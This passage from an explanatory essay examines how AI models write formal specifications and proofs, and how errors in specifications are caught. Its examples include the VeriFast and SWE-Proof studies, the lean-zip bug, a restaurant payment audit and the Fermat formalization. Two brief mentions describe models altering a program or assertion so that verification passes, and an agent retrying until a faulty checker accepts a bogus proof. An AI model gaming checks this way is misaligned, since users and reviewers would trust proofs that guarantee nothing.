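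Xu and colleagues also found that reasoning makes a large difference. On the older part of the benchmark, the small model Qwen3-32B succeeded on its first attempt 6% of the time without reasoning and 27% with it. In most cases, models also altered the program or assertion less often with reasoning on. The results for GPT-5.5 without reasoning may therefore not hold for agents that can reason and use tools. No study described here measured how often faulty code misleads a strong reasoning agent into writing a wrong specification when the agent gets no warning.

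### Real software and newer models

Contest problems have much clearer requirements than most software. They specify the permitted inputs, define the answer exactly and include examples, and they don't have to cover events such as a sensor failure. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large programs or to requirements that involve complicated assumptions about the environment.

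SWE-Proof, by Ma and colleagues, is closer to ordinary programming work because it uses 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source Python projects. In one report, a user complained that a plotting program sometimes cut off part of a histogram. The fix has to calculate a box around all the points to be drawn. The formal specification requires every point to lie inside the box and each side of the box to touch at least one point. The second requirement rules out boxes that are larger than necessary.

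The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8, an agent much stronger than the models in the VeriFast study. It resolved 85.0% of the issues without a formal specification, and did no better when told to write its own specification and verify its fix against it. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, it resolved 95.1%. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still had a flaw that verification could reveal.

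The agent's own specifications passed the researchers' audit only 56% of the time. Those that failed were usually too weak, covering only part of the required behaviour, rather than wrong because they followed faulty code. Wang, Chen and colleagues found a different pattern, possibly because the task was different. A bug report states that the existing code is wrong, so an agent has less reason to use that code as a guide.

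Specifications failed the audit for 92% of the unresolved issues and 51% of the resolved ones. If the agent resolved about 85% of the issues, these figures imply an overall pass rate of about 43%, not the reported 56%, so the percentages may come from different sets of runs. Bad specifications may not have caused the failed fixes, because a confusing issue makes both more likely. The experiment with supplied specifications is better evidence, but an AI agent drafted its "correct" specifications with access to the right fix and the hidden tests, which a team facing a new bug would not have. The drafts then had to pass a long series of checks.

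Beyond Type-checking (Nair and colleagues, October 2026) tested four ways of getting GPT-5.6 Sol to write specifications in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, for 350 existing tasks. On the 189 tasks from one collection, VERINA, between 85% and 96% of attempts produced a specification that Lean accepted as well formed. When the researchers tested what these specifications meant, 185 of the 756 attempts passed and 469 did not. But 357 of those 469 had run into errors in the scoring software, and the other 112 were inconclusive. The study therefore gives no usable estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol writes a correct specification.

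*AutoSpec* (2026), a benchmark from November, tests even newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Despite its name, it supplies the specifications, and models write only the proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 73.0% of 159 tasks. Better proof writing will remove an accidental safeguard. Many faulty programs in Wang, Chen and colleagues' experiment failed verification only because no proof could be found, and a better prover with the same specifications would have let more of them through.

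## AI-written proofs in real software and in mathematics

AI models also write proofs about software that people already use. In the largest such project, the main requirement for every program was that it must not crash, so nobody had to work out what each program was for. Proofs about what a particular program should do are harder to judge. In mathematics, by contrast, a one-line statement can have a proof that is millions of lines long.

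### No crashes in 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes, a technique called fuzzing. To fuzz a library, someone writes a short test program that passes each input to it.

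These existing tests supplied the properties. The project converted them into formal specifications automatically, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), so Claude did not choose what to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the bounds. For each of 239 tests and every input x, Claude proved that

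size of x < 64 MB ⇒ the test program, given x, exits normally

A normal exit means no crash, no memory error (such as writing past the end of an array) and no failed assertion.

The proofs took a few weeks, and Rocq checked all of them. They fill about 180 million lines, roughly 33 for every processor instruction in a typical program.

OpenNET reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. These included logic errors and memory errors, such as a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the proof applies to the changed version. The 239 tests are the successes from a larger set, since Anthropic is publishing the specifications of targets that Claude could not prove.

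The guarantee leaves out a lot. If a test checks only for crashes, an XML library that returned an empty document for every file would pass. Some tests also check results, and the proof covers more in those cases. But it doesn't cover functions that no test calls, or programs that use the library from several threads at once.

The proofs also concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors, within a model of Linux and a fixed memory budget. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, for which a compiler produces a different program. The bug fixes change the source code, so they help everyone who installs them, but the theorem does not carry over to the x86 program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V. Leip's team has published a proof about one complete x86 program running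 on Linux, which it believes is the first such proof.

### A bug underneath a verified program

In spring 2026 a programmer set an AI agent to look for faults in lean-zip, a compression program that ten other AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The programmer's account is *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that, for any data smaller than 1 GB,

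decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

This specification is weak on its own because two functions that return their data unchanged would satisfy it, but lean-zip has other proofs about the compression method itself. The theorem also doesn't cover files that lean-zip did not create, which are the files an attacker would send.

The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent, Claude, would not give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran almost 106 million tests in about 19 hours and found two bugs. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger either bug if the size recorded for its contents is enormous.

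The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, C++ code that compiled Lean programs use to manage memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n, because it needs some space for its own records. The largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and if a file claims to hold that many bytes, the sum is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

The computer keeps only the last 64 bits of the result, which equal 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, and the program can then write far more data than fits in them. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then. No theorem about lean-zip covered the C++ code, so the M in M, P ⊢ S was false, as it was for seL4's cache operations.

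The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. It tried to allocate the amount of memory stated in the file, and the program crashed. The ordinary unzip program first checks the stated amount against the size of the file. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader, so this was a bug in unverified code, although the programmer calls it a missing specification. Exposing it would have taken a specification that limits how much memory the reader may request, since proving a round-trip theorem for archives would not necessarily have revealed it.

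Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. This is only limited evidence for the proofs, because Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, with or without theorems. The search also concentrated on crashes and memory errors, so it was poorly suited to finding wrong output.

### A restaurant's payment system

Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, examined the card payment system at Dubray's own restaurant in Kirkland, Washington. Claude models had written the code. Besides not crashing, it has to keep the restaurant's register, the card terminal and the payment processor, Finix, in agreement. The register can't communicate with the terminal directly, so it polls Finix for updates every two seconds.

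In one part of the study, seven AI models read about 3,000 lines of source material and wrote specifications of the register's behaviour. Dubray graded the specifications against 101 recorded steps from 23 scenarios. Each step consists of the register's state, an action and the resulting state, and a specification passes if it predicts the resulting state. The recordings came from the real code, but it was connected to an emulator, a program that imitates Finix.

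Each model wrote five specifications in each of three formats: a plain function, the specification language TLA+, and a format based on SAM, a programming pattern that Dubray invented. The table gives the average share of steps passed.

| Model | Plain function | TLA+ | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 88.3% | 98.8% |
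| Mistral Large | 97.0% | 34.5% | 79.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.8% | 79.6% | 0% |
| Devstral | 92.7% | 65.7% | 58.2% |
| Leanstral | 87.7% | 47.5% | 64.6% |

Many of the low scores come from specifications that could not run, rather than from wrong predictions. The logic in Haiku's SAM specifications was mostly correct, but all five copied from the restaurant's code a way of connecting actions that did not work in the required format. Other errors were in the logic itself. All five of Mistral Large's plain functions left out the rule for a card payment that Finix approves for less than the full price.

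These scores measure agreement with the code, and the code was wrong in places. In two of the recorded scenarios, the register accepted $16.80 for an order of $21.80 and marked the order as paid. A specification could get full marks only by reproducing this mistake. The grading suited Dubray's aim of comparing formats, but a specification with a perfect score could still be wrong about what the register should do.

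The code was also unusually easy to specify, because it contained an explicit table of states and transitions. Dubray says the models' task was closer to transcription than to working out the behaviour of unstructured code. Results for other systems are much worse. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models wrote almost flawless syntax but matched the real code only about 46% of the time. When researchers asked Claude to specify the version of the Raft protocol used in Etcd, a distributed database, its answer passed every check but was essentially the specification from the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd.

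Dubray also used Claude agents to audit the payment code. The audit started from six rules that they inferred from the code and its comments. The rule against losing a charge amounts to this:

Finix has charged the card, and the register shows "declined" or "cancelled" ⇒ the register has recorded the payment or saved a note to check it later

A model checker then tried every possible sequence of events in a small model of the register and Finix. The rules it checked held on the main paths, even when messages got lost. But when Dubray added five less common kinds of failure, one at a time, each broke a rule. The audit found seven gaps in total, and the experimenters reproduced three by running the real code with the emulator.

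In the most serious case, an employee cancels a sale while the register's payment request is still on its way to Finix, so there is no payment to cancel yet. Finix then creates the payment, and the customer taps a card and is charged. The register shows the sale as cancelled and has no record that would make it check again. A proof that the program never crashes would not have exposed this error or the underpaid orders, because the program keeps running normally in both cases.

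Dubray found the most revealing error outside the audit, by trying one request on Finix's test server. If the register sends the same request twice, Finix's reply identifies the payment that already exists. The code looked for the identifier in a field that the real reply does not contain. The emulator's reply did contain that field, because the same author and the same family of models had produced both the code and the emulator and had misread Finix's interface in the same way. The recordings, the code and the formal model agreed with one another, but one recovery procedure could never run. The harm was limited because a more general procedure saved a note about the payment. Still, De Millo and colleagues' demand for independence evidently applies to descriptions of the environment as well as to specifications.

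One requirement was also mistaken. An early version of the repair issued refunds automatically. Dubray, as the owner, objected that the register could not restrict refunds to particular employees, so the change would have let every employee issue them. A model checker could not have detected this problem, because nobody had written down who was allowed to refund a payment.

The evidence comes from one system, and Claude models wrote the code, the formal models and the repair. Dubray acknowledges this circularity, but most of the findings are unfavorable to the restaurant's own software, which makes them easier to believe.

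The audit was still worth doing, and it took only about a day of mostly automated work. A flawed model can help engineers find bugs because they can check each suspected bug against the real program. Tolmach and Klaus give another example, in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software packages and got 16 proposed fixes. They point out that such a run doesn't show whether the remaining code is correct. If the model leaves out an error path, the proofs will still succeed.

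### One line to read, 13 million to check

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of a theorem that mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 350 years. Claude wrote the proof in Lean in 11 days, largely on its own. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but what it proves is short. For whole numbers n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

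aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

To check that Claude proved the right thing, a reader has to compare this sentence with its Lean version and confirm that the symbols have their usual meanings. Anyone who remembers school algebra can follow the statement, and many people know enough Lean to check the translation. The reader doesn't have to check the statements of the intermediate theorems. If Claude had misstated one and still proved it, the misstated version would be a true theorem, and Lean would let Claude use it only to prove what follows from it.

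Machine-checked proofs still depend on the checker working correctly. Five days after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which shows Lean accepting a very short, bogus proof of the same theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Anyone can run the long proof through a corrected version, so the bug is no reason to doubt the theorem. But it weakens Monniaux and Boulmé's argument about CompCert that nobody was likely to trigger a bug in the checker by accident without noticing. An AI agent that tries thousands of variations until the checker accepts one has many more chances to trigger such a bug, and may not notice.

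AI models also misstate mathematics, even when the statement is short. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which a translation model received a deliberately false claim: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is

3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ = 45

The model translated the claim into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, never 5, so the condition can never be true and the false claim becomes provable, as with a self-contradictory precondition. Every specially trained translation model tested made silent corrections of this kind, and the models that were best at translating true statements made the most.

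In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both figures are shares of all the statements, about a third of those that Lean accepted differed in meaning from the original.

A mathematician who reads the translated claim about 3ˣ would probably spot the problem within a minute, but an expert may never read a statement in a collection of thousands. Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme exception because so many people care how it is stated.

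### Generic and application-specific properties

"No memory errors" is a generic property: it means the same thing in every program, so projects can share one definition. If Anthropic and Theorem had defined it wrongly, the mistake could have affected all 239 proofs, but anyone examining any of them could have noticed it. "The register never marks an underpaid order as paid" is specific to one application. Each such rule needs its own formal statement, and usually only a few people know enough to check it.

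Generic properties also suit automatic tools, which can detect a crash without information about the program's purpose. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures such tools detect. Somebody has to write down such a rule before anyone can prove that the program obeys it.

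An explicit rule for one application can still be short. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from a blockchain, a shared ledger on which users pay a fee for each transaction. The design has complicated exceptions that determine when an account may spend its reserve, but the requirement is simple. If the network accepts a transaction, the account must be able to pay the fee when the transaction runs. In 2025, engineers spent four person-weeks proving by hand that a model of the design meets this requirement. A reader can judge the rule without following the exceptions, but only someone who knows the system is likely to notice if another rule is missing.

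Security protocols usually need longer formal statements than mathematical theorems do. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which people had to review over dozens of rounds. Checking the statement of a mathematical theorem was manageable because it was only a few lines long, but checking a full cryptographic protocol could mean reading a thousand lines of Lean. The team had Claude put the Lean beside the English, which made the two considerably easier to compare. They found this review much less work than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

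In the largest application-specific example so far, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's own library as it runs on 64-bit Arm processors. One property is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. An AI agent drafted the specifications under human guidance, and other agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.

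Forward secrecy is specific to secure communication, but cryptographers have studied it for decades, so plenty of people are competent to read a specification of it. Length is the bigger problem, because the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust, about three times the length of seL4's C code. At 200 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 130 hours. Other projects can reuse the processor description, so that part of the work needs doing only once.

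Less famous properties can also have readers if they come from published standards. As part of the 123-library work, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the public document that defines the zlib format. Programmers have read that document and written software from it since 1996, so they have had plenty of time to find mistakes in it. Most business software has no such document, and at the restaurant the refund rule existed only in the owner's head.

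## Experiments on catching specification errors

People who read a specification can miss errors in it, so researchers and engineers have tried more systematic checks. They run examples through the specification, alter the program, question users, compare the specification with an older system, prove what follows from it, or monitor its assumptions while the software is in use. Each method is good at finding some kinds of error, but none reliably finds a requirement that nobody has thought of.

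### Running examples through a specification

A short Java method swaps the case of a letter. It turns b into B and B into b, and returns any other character unchanged. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, give a specification that an AI model wrote for it. With characters ordered by their numeric codes, it amounts to this:

Precondition: A ≤ c ≤ z

Postcondition: a ≤ c ≤ z ⇒ A ≤ result ≤ Z

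The verifier OpenJML accepted the specification despite errors in its postcondition and precondition. The postcondition is too weak because it allows any capital letter as the result for b and any character for B. The precondition is too strict because it excludes characters such as + and ~, which the method handles correctly. OpenJML also accepts a specification whose only postcondition is "true", which every result satisfies.

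The Spec-Harness tool checks a specification against particular values. It replaces the method body with a stub that fixes one input and one output, then uses the verifier to check whether the specification allows that pair. Four cases are enough to show what is wrong with the specification here.

| Input | Output | Should be allowed | Is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | B | Yes | Yes |
| b | C | No | Yes |
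| B | 7 | No | Yes |
| + | + | Yes | No, the precondition excludes + |

The tool scores how often the precondition admits valid inputs, how often it excludes invalid ones, how often the postcondition accepts right outputs, and how often it rejects wrong ones. An engineer can tell from these scores which clause to change and whether to strengthen or weaken it. Because a verifier sometimes fails to prove a true statement, the tool tries to prove both that the specification allows a case and that it forbids the case. If neither proof succeeds, the tool leaves the case out of the scores.

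Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 specifications that OpenJML had accepted, nearly all of them written by AI models. About 23% had no postcondition. Only 35.6% both accepted at least three-quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Most of the models were old or small, so 35.6% is a poor estimate for current models.

Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use AI, fills in templates and deletes every clause that the verifier refutes. On one collection of 120 methods, the verifier accepted Houdini's specifications for 94%, but only 2% passed the test on outputs. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulated. In nine out of ten accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

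The scores also helped AI agents write better specifications. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.1 Sol, produced a verified specification that passed the output test for 60% of those 120 methods without the scores and 75% with them. On a harder set, the share rose from 25% to 41%. The researchers measured this on examples the agent had not seen. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained less. On the harder set, the verifier accepted 68% of its specifications without the scores and 45% with them. A stronger postcondition is harder to prove, and each agent had only ten tool calls per method.

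Two experienced Java programmers judged 100 specifications, and the output test's results matched their judgments on 67. Most of the mismatches involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs, which the output test doesn't measure.

A more basic limit is that the outputs treated as correct came from running the program itself. If the program is faulty, its wrong outputs become the standard, and a specification that repeats the error scores well. The examples reached about 98% of the branches in the programs, but branch coverage doesn't detect a necessary branch that the programmer left out.

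### Altering the program

If someone breaks a program and the proof still succeeds, the specification is probably too weak, as with IronFleet's missing check for repeated requests. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) automates this test for Dafny with 40 kinds of alteration and applies them to 794 real programs. A manual review of some altered programs that still passed verification found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

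An altered program that passes verification may behave exactly like the original, in which case it does not show a gap in the specification. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) therefore also looks for an input on which the two programs give different results. One example program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also passes. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the altered one returns 0. Anyone can confirm this by running both programs, without trusting the tool that found the difference.

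Silva and colleagues checked whether the specifications of 3,910 routines from two benchmarks allow more than one result, and found that 3,323 (85%) do. In one benchmark, people had labelled the specifications "strong" or "weak", and 20 of the 218 labels were wrong. In 19 of those 20 cases, a weak specification was labelled strong. In the other benchmark, among files with a single routine, 70% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. This is good evidence against relying on labels, whether from people or from software.

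However, some specifications allow two results on purpose. For example, a route planner may be allowed to return any of several equally short routes. Someone who knows the requirement has to decide whether the variation is intended.

Altering the program is a poor way to find clauses that are too strict. With the AI-written specification, verification failed for 36% of 33 altered versions of the case-swapping method. Removing the mistaken precondition raised this only to 39%, while an exact specification raised it to 94%.

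Running both the correct program and faulty versions of it can show whether an assertion is too strict or too weak. A useful assertion has to pass in the correct program and fail in at least some of the faulty ones. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) applies this test to assertions inside a program that merges overlapping intervals. The assertion "the list has at least zero intervals" is useless because it also holds in the faulty versions. The assertion "no intervals overlap" is too strict at the start because it fails when the correct program runs on ordinary input. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.63 on the correct programs but only 0.26 on the faulty ones, so weak assertions were a bigger problem for it than overly strict ones.

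### Asking the user about concrete cases

Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reasonable answer is [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number. Another is [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that occurs more than once. A user who couldn't read a formal specification could still say which answer is right.

TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research and two universities, uses such questions to choose between AI-written programs. It works in four steps:

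1. An AI model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. The tool runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly, and the user says whether the test is right.
4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and may then ask about another test.

The approved tests remain as a partial specification. To choose a question, the tool gives each test a score:

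score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

where the two groups are the candidates that pass the test and those that fail it. If ten candidates split five and five, the score is 1, and either answer removes half of them. If they split nine and one, the score is about 0.11.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 15 programmers. Nine were from universities, although Lahiri's survey calls the group professional developers. Each programmer did three tasks, with a different assistant for each. The assistant offered up to five programs, and the programmer had to pick the correct one or say that there was none.

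| What the assistant did first | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Asked nothing | 40% |
| Showed two tests and asked whether each was right | 84% |
| Showed two inputs and asked for the outputs | 64% |

Only the 84% differs from the 40% by more than chance could easily explain. The conditions were also favourable because the researchers had chosen tests that each exposed one or two of the faulty programs.

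Users' mistakes account for part of the difference between 84% and 64%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. A suggested answer evidently helps when it is right, but Fakhoury and colleagues point out that users might not have noticed the error if the tool had suggested 3. A wrong reply makes the tool discard every correct program.

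The researchers also simulated a user who never makes mistakes. On one set of short Python problems, GPT-4-turbo's preferred program was correct 70% of the time without questions, 81% after one question and 83% after five.

The scoring rule can miss errors that all the candidate programs share. Suppose every candidate keeps one copy of each number, but the user wants repeated numbers removed altogether. All the candidates then give the same output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], so any test with that input scores 0 and goes to the bottom of the list. Asking the user would be most useful in this case because every candidate is wrong.

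An AI model can also write test cases from the requirement before anyone writes a program or a specification. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) asked GPT-5 for example situations that meet or violate each of 43 requirements. They then checked thousands of wrong specifications against these examples. People had written the specifications, and many of them were students. The tests missed 38% of the wrong specifications on average with one example of each kind per requirement, and 6.4% with five of each kind.

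These averages cover only the requirements for which all of GPT-5's situations were right, which was 35 of the 43 in the largest test. A team without a correct specification to compare against couldn't filter out the other requirements, so it should expect worse results.

One set of bad tests was for the rule "A professor cannot teach colleagues". At this university, professors can also enrol as students, and "colleagues" was meant to cover only professors who teach a course together. Many of the students who wrote specifications took it to mean all other professors, and GPT-5 made the same mistake in all three runs. Its tests for this rule would have accepted the students' mistaken specification and rejected the correct one.

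### Comparing the specification with an older system

Amazon's cloud business checks each request to its services against the customer's access policies to decide whether to allow it. The software that does this handles a billion requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon spent four years replacing the original Java program with a verified one written in Dafny.

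No complete specification existed, so the team reconstructed one from the old code and its documentation. They made it executable so they could run it and the old program on the same policies and requests. Purely random requests would almost always be denied, which would test very little, so the engineers wrote generators for requests likely to match the policies. These tests revealed 13 differences between an early version of the specification and the old program.

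Throughout 2023 the team ran the new program alongside the old one on live requests, while the old one still made the decisions. They began with 0.1% of the requests they could sample and gradually increased to 100%. This exposed seven more mismatches, all of which came from the specification rather than the proofs or the tools.

One mismatch arose because the old program used milliseconds and the specification did not. The engineers had left them out to keep the specification and proofs simple, reasoning that a policy change takes seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. If a policy allows access up to 12:00:00.500 and a request arrives at 12:00:00.700, the old program denies it, but the new program treats both times as 12:00:00 and allows it. Other mismatches involved unusual text characters and patterns with wildcards.

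The team corrected every mismatch they found. The final version matched the old program on 10^15 decisions, about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. Amazon put it into service in 2024 without incident.

Of the records of verified software described so far, this one most clearly supports the view that the remaining errors are in the specification, because the comparison would have exposed a fault in the proved code or the compiler just as readily, provided the fault changed a decision. But the team also had to reproduce a program about ten years old, including details that nobody had written down, which is an unusual requirement. A team free to choose its own rules might have left out milliseconds without making an error.

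The same method can preserve old mistakes. If the old program wrongly allowed a request, a correct specification would conflict with it, and an engineer might change the specification to match the program. If the specification contained the same mistake, the two would match and nobody would investigate. Dubray's recordings of the restaurant register had this defect, since they counted an underpaid order as paid.

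Amazon had a good reason to accept the risk. Customers had built their policies around what the old program did, so a sudden correction could disrupt them as much as a new fault. When engineers find a mismatch, they can still ask which side is right before they change anything.

### Proving consequences of the specification

Amazon's team also proved 52 general statements about the specification. One of them comes from the public documentation, which promises customers that an explicit denial overrides any permission:

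some policy contains a denial that matches the request ⇒ the answer is "deny"

The specification looks for a matching denial before a matching permission. If its author had reversed these steps, a request that matched both would be allowed, and the proof of the one-line rule would fail. A customer can judge that rule without reading the thousands of lines behind it.

A specification that denied every request would satisfy the rule, so the team would need other statements to exclude that case. The rule also depends on how the specification defines "matches". The error about milliseconds was in the conditions for a match, so the proof would have succeeded despite it. Proving a consequence of the specification tests only the parts that the consequence doesn't assume to be correct.

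Some consequences, such as the rule that each input has only one possible result, require no knowledge of the application. Silva and colleagues check this rule by writing a small program that calls the routine twice with the same input, then using Dafny to try to prove, from the specification alone, that the two results are equal. A successful proof rules out the kind of weakness in the ladder example, but a specification that requires the wrong result can still pass.

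A self-contradictory precondition would make this proof succeed for the wrong reason. The tool therefore has Dafny try to prove "false" under the same assumptions, and rejects the specification if Dafny succeeds. A failed attempt is less informative, since Dafny may have missed a contradiction.

### Monitoring assumptions while the system runs

These methods mostly test what a specification requires, but a proof also depends on assumptions about the world. Engineers can monitor some of these assumptions by writing them as conditions that the program checks as it runs, and deciding in advance what the program should do if one is false. Lahiri notes that run-time checks cover every execution in production, but that they slow the program down and detect an error only when something triggers it.

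Some assumptions are easy to monitor. If Chapar's servers numbered their packets, a repeated number would reveal a duplicate and a gap would reveal a loss or delay. Other assumptions involve things the machine can't observe. The zoo's computer would need another sensor to detect somebody jumping the barrier, and in the handbrake example, no sensor could detect whether the driver wants to set off.

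Spacecraft accidents show that detecting a false assumption may not be enough to prevent an accident. Ariane 5's software detected the overflow but responded by shutting down. When two values disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Hakuto-R's software detected the conflicting altitudes and discarded the correct one.

Detecting a problem is more useful when the software can respond safely without knowing the cause. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that compared the two sensors could have stopped pushing the nose down when they disagreed, whichever was at fault. Mars Polar Lander had no such option close to the ground, because stopping the engines too early or too late could destroy it.

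Accident reports can't show how often monitoring succeeds. After launch, Amazon's team kept the old authorization program running in the background for a month, found no differences from the new one, and turned it off. The comparison tested whether the earlier traffic had been typical and whether Java's standard libraries behave as described in about 1,500 lines of unproved statements in the Dafny code. It would have missed any error in those lines that never changed a decision.

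### Which errors each method can find

No experiment has compared all six methods on the same specifications, so the entries below are judgements based on how the methods work and on the cases above.

| Method | Wrong clause | Weak clause | Over-strict clause | Missing requirement | False assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with known answers | Yes, if an example reaches it | Yes, if there are examples of wrong outputs | Yes, if an example reaches it | Only if someone wrote an example of it | No |
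| Altered programs | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Only if the program already meets it | No |
| Questions to the user | Yes, if the user answers correctly | Yes | Yes | Only if a question happens to raise it | Rarely |
| Comparison with an older system | Yes, unless the old system is wrong too | Only if the old system's result is not allowed, or results are compared one to one | Yes | Only if the old system meets it | Sometimes, for the platform |
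| Proved consequences | Yes, if it conflicts with one | Yes, if a consequence depends on it | Rarely | Only if someone stated it | No, but the proof may force someone to write it down |
| Monitoring | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the system can measure it |

Missing requirements are the hardest to find because a check needs both a case and a verdict on that case. For most of the rules that Cunha and Macedo studied, four well-chosen situations, two of each kind, would have exposed every wrong specification in their collection. GPT-5's ten tests caught them all for only five rules. Choosing the right four situations would have required knowing the mistakes in advance, so the difficulty was in thinking of the cases, and running more tests of familiar cases would have helped little.

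Some methods produce cases that nobody thought of. Altering IronFleet's server revealed that the specification did not mention repeated requests, and live traffic gave Amazon's engineers text they had not anticipated. In both cases, existing software already handled the situation, so its behaviour showed what the result should be. A team building something new has no such software. It can generate millions of strange inputs, but a person has to look at the results and recognise an unacceptable one.

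Some missing requirements can't appear in a test because the specification cannot express them. The early models of WPA2, for example, could not describe key installation. If a model of the restaurant's register records orders and payments but not employees, it treats a refund by the manager and a refund by a new waiter as the same event. Every test of refunds could pass without anyone learning that only some employees should be able to issue them.

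## Relying on a proof when AI drafted both the code and the specification

Many checks on a specification compare two readings of one requirement, such as the programmer's and the specifier's, or the author's and the reviewer's. They expose a mistake only if the readings differ. When one AI model writes both the code and the specification, it can misread the requirement and put the same mistake into both, and the proof then succeeds because the code matches the specification.

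*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote security software together with its specifications. One of the programs implements SSH, a protocol for encrypted connections. The SSH standard derives each key by hashing four values in a fixed order: K, H, X and a session identifier. The agent swapped H and X, and the verifier reported no error because the program's specification didn't include the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, still worked because it doesn't depend on these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed.

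If the agent had also written a specification of the key derivation, based on the same misreading, the code would have met it. A test between the agent's own client and server would also have passed, because both would have computed the same wrong key. OpenSSH exposed the mistake because other people had written its code from the standard.

### What shared blind spots do to a review

The effect on a review is easy to calculate. All the figures here are invented. Suppose 5% of specifications contain a serious error, and an independent reviewer misses 20% of those errors. After the review,

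5% × 20% = 1%

of the specifications are still wrong. Now suppose the reviewer shares 60% of the author's blind spots, so that 60% of the errors look right to both of them. The reviewer misses all of these and 20% of the rest, which leaves

5% × (60% + 40% × 20%) = 3.4%

of the specifications wrong. With e for the share of specifications that contain an error, s for the share of those errors in common blind spots, and m for the share of the other errors that the reviewer misses, the general formula is

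e × (s + (1 − s)m)

| Review | Wrong specifications left per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| One independent reviewer who misses 20% | 10 |
| Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% | 2 |
| One reviewer who shares 60% of the blind spots and misses 20% of the rest | 34 |
| The same, but misses only 5% of the rest | 31 |
| Two reviewers who both share the same 60% and each miss 20% of the rest | 31 |

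With shared blind spots, neither a more careful reviewer nor an additional one gets the number below e × s, which is 30. Real blind spots are less absolute, since sharing one may only make a reviewer more likely to miss an error. But the calculation shows the need to measure how often a reviewer misses the errors that this particular author makes. A good score on errors that somebody else planted can be misleading.

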